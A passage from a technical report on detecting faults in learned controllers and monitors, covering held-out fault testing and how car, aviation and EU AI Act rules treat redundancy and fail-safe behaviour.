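A detector tuned on known faults may detect only the symptoms its developers injected. The warehouse vehicle's monitor detects a frozen sensor after five identical readings, or 0.10 seconds. If a new sensor's output instead jitters by a millimetre around the stuck value, this rule never triggers. The residual does pass 0.2 m, but at full speed it takes 0.16 seconds to get three such readings. The vehicle travels another 12 cm in the extra 0.06 seconds, and if the fault occurs at the worst moment, it hits the wall at about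 0.7 m/s.

*FaultGene* uses 600 combinations of scenario and fault for refinement and keeps 200 others for the final evaluation. This is better than testing on the same combinations, but a new combination can still pair a familiar fault with a familiar scenario. A stricter test is to withhold one kind of fault, tune the detector on the rest, test it on the missing kind, and repeat this for every kind.

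Suh and colleagues' training experiment suggests how large the difference can be, although it concerns a controller, not a detector. They trained π0.5 with black images in 20% of the samples. The trained version completed 94.7% of its tasks with the scene camera black, but 53.0% with the camera frozen, a fault the training had not included. Without the special training, π0.5 completed 2.7% with the camera frozen. A developer who tested the trained version only on black images would have expected it to handle a frozen camera far better than it did. Once developers use the withheld faults to improve the detector, those faults are no longer unfamiliar, and the next assessment needs new ones.

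### Standards for cars and aircraft

Standards differ in how much of the design and testing they prescribe. ISO 26262 classifies a car's hazards at levels A to D and sets numerical targets for hardware. At level D, the 2018 edition allows at most 1% of the relevant hardware's failure rate to come from faults that can cause the hazard by themselves and that no safety mechanism covers. This percentage is weighted by how often each part fails, so passing tests on 99% of an arbitrary list of injected faults does not meet the target. The standard also sets out a development process and recommends test methods, but the developer must decide from the hazards how many range sensors a car needs and whether it should stop or drive on when one fails.

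ISO 21448 covers the misread glass wall, which has no comparable hardware target. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It relies largely on a reasoned argument that the learned component is safe enough for its task.

The UN's approach to automated driving systems also depends on the manufacturer's safety case, which authorities examine along with the company's safety management and test results. Stolte and colleagues noted that an earlier UN description of a fail-safe response for automated vehicles did not distinguish it from other ways of tolerating faults. A manufacturer therefore has to define its own terms before it can claim to meet them.

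China is going further on one fault, the loss of communication or remote assistance. The mandatory standard mentioned earlier would make cars handle this loss on their own, and according to 凤凰网, its drafters completed the version for approval on 16 June 2026. Under such a rule, a car could not wait indefinitely for an answer. The press account gives no required manoeuvre or number of tests, so the developer would still have to show that stopping in the lane, for instance, is reasonable on an elevated road.

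In aviation, the required failure probabilities are too small to demonstrate by flying alone. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion flight hours for "extremely improbable" events. Demonstrating this would take three billion flight hours without such an event, or more than 300,000 years with one aircraft. Engineers instead combine measured failure rates with analysis and use fault injection to check individual steps of the safety argument.

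ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, specifies a runtime assurance structure for aircraft that is much like the Simplex architecture, but leaves the monitored limits and the recovery manoeuvre to the applicant. The structure alone is not enough if a trained network supplies the monitor's distance reading.

SAE ARP6983 (EUROCAE ED-324 in Europe) is aimed at that problem. It covers the development of learned components for aviation, including their requirements, data and verification after training. Both this document and the UN text on automated driving have gone through several drafts, so a safety case should name the version and date it relies on.

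### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mentions redundancy but does not require it. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Robustness "may be achieved" through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article sets no number of channels, miss rate or test method, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

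The Act also uses "fail-safe" in a sense close to what this report calls fail-passive. *Recital 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur. Article 15 lists such plans as a form of redundancy, whereas the IAEA's definition excludes safety that comes from activating a redundant system. A developer who wants to rely on Article 15 should describe the intended behaviour after each fault instead of citing the term "fail-safe".

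The application dates changed in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Whether a product's developer must follow Article 15 directly depends on the section of Annex I in which its law appears:

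| Product | Section | How Article 15 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump with a learned controller | A | Directly, from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits it because medical law protects equally well |
| Warehouse vehicle (machinery) | B since the amendment | Through new requirements in the machinery regulation, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft | B | Through aviation rules, whose drafters must take the Act's requirements into account |
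| Car | B | Through vehicle approval rules, not directly |

For the warehouse vehicle, the Commission has to write the relevant high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation. Until separate standards exist, manufacturers may show conformity using the standards adopted under the AI Act. The aviation change is smaller. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the amendment, seven articles of the aviation regulation gain the same paragraph on AI safety components.

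Under the amendment, a component now also counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. A learned obstacle monitor meets the first condition, and a learned controller with no safety purpose can meet the second.

Systems already on the market are largely exempt. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The recital explaining this does not specify whether retraining a network counts as a significant change. For an insulin pump whose manufacturer updates the learned controller every few months, the answer could determine whether Article 15 applies.
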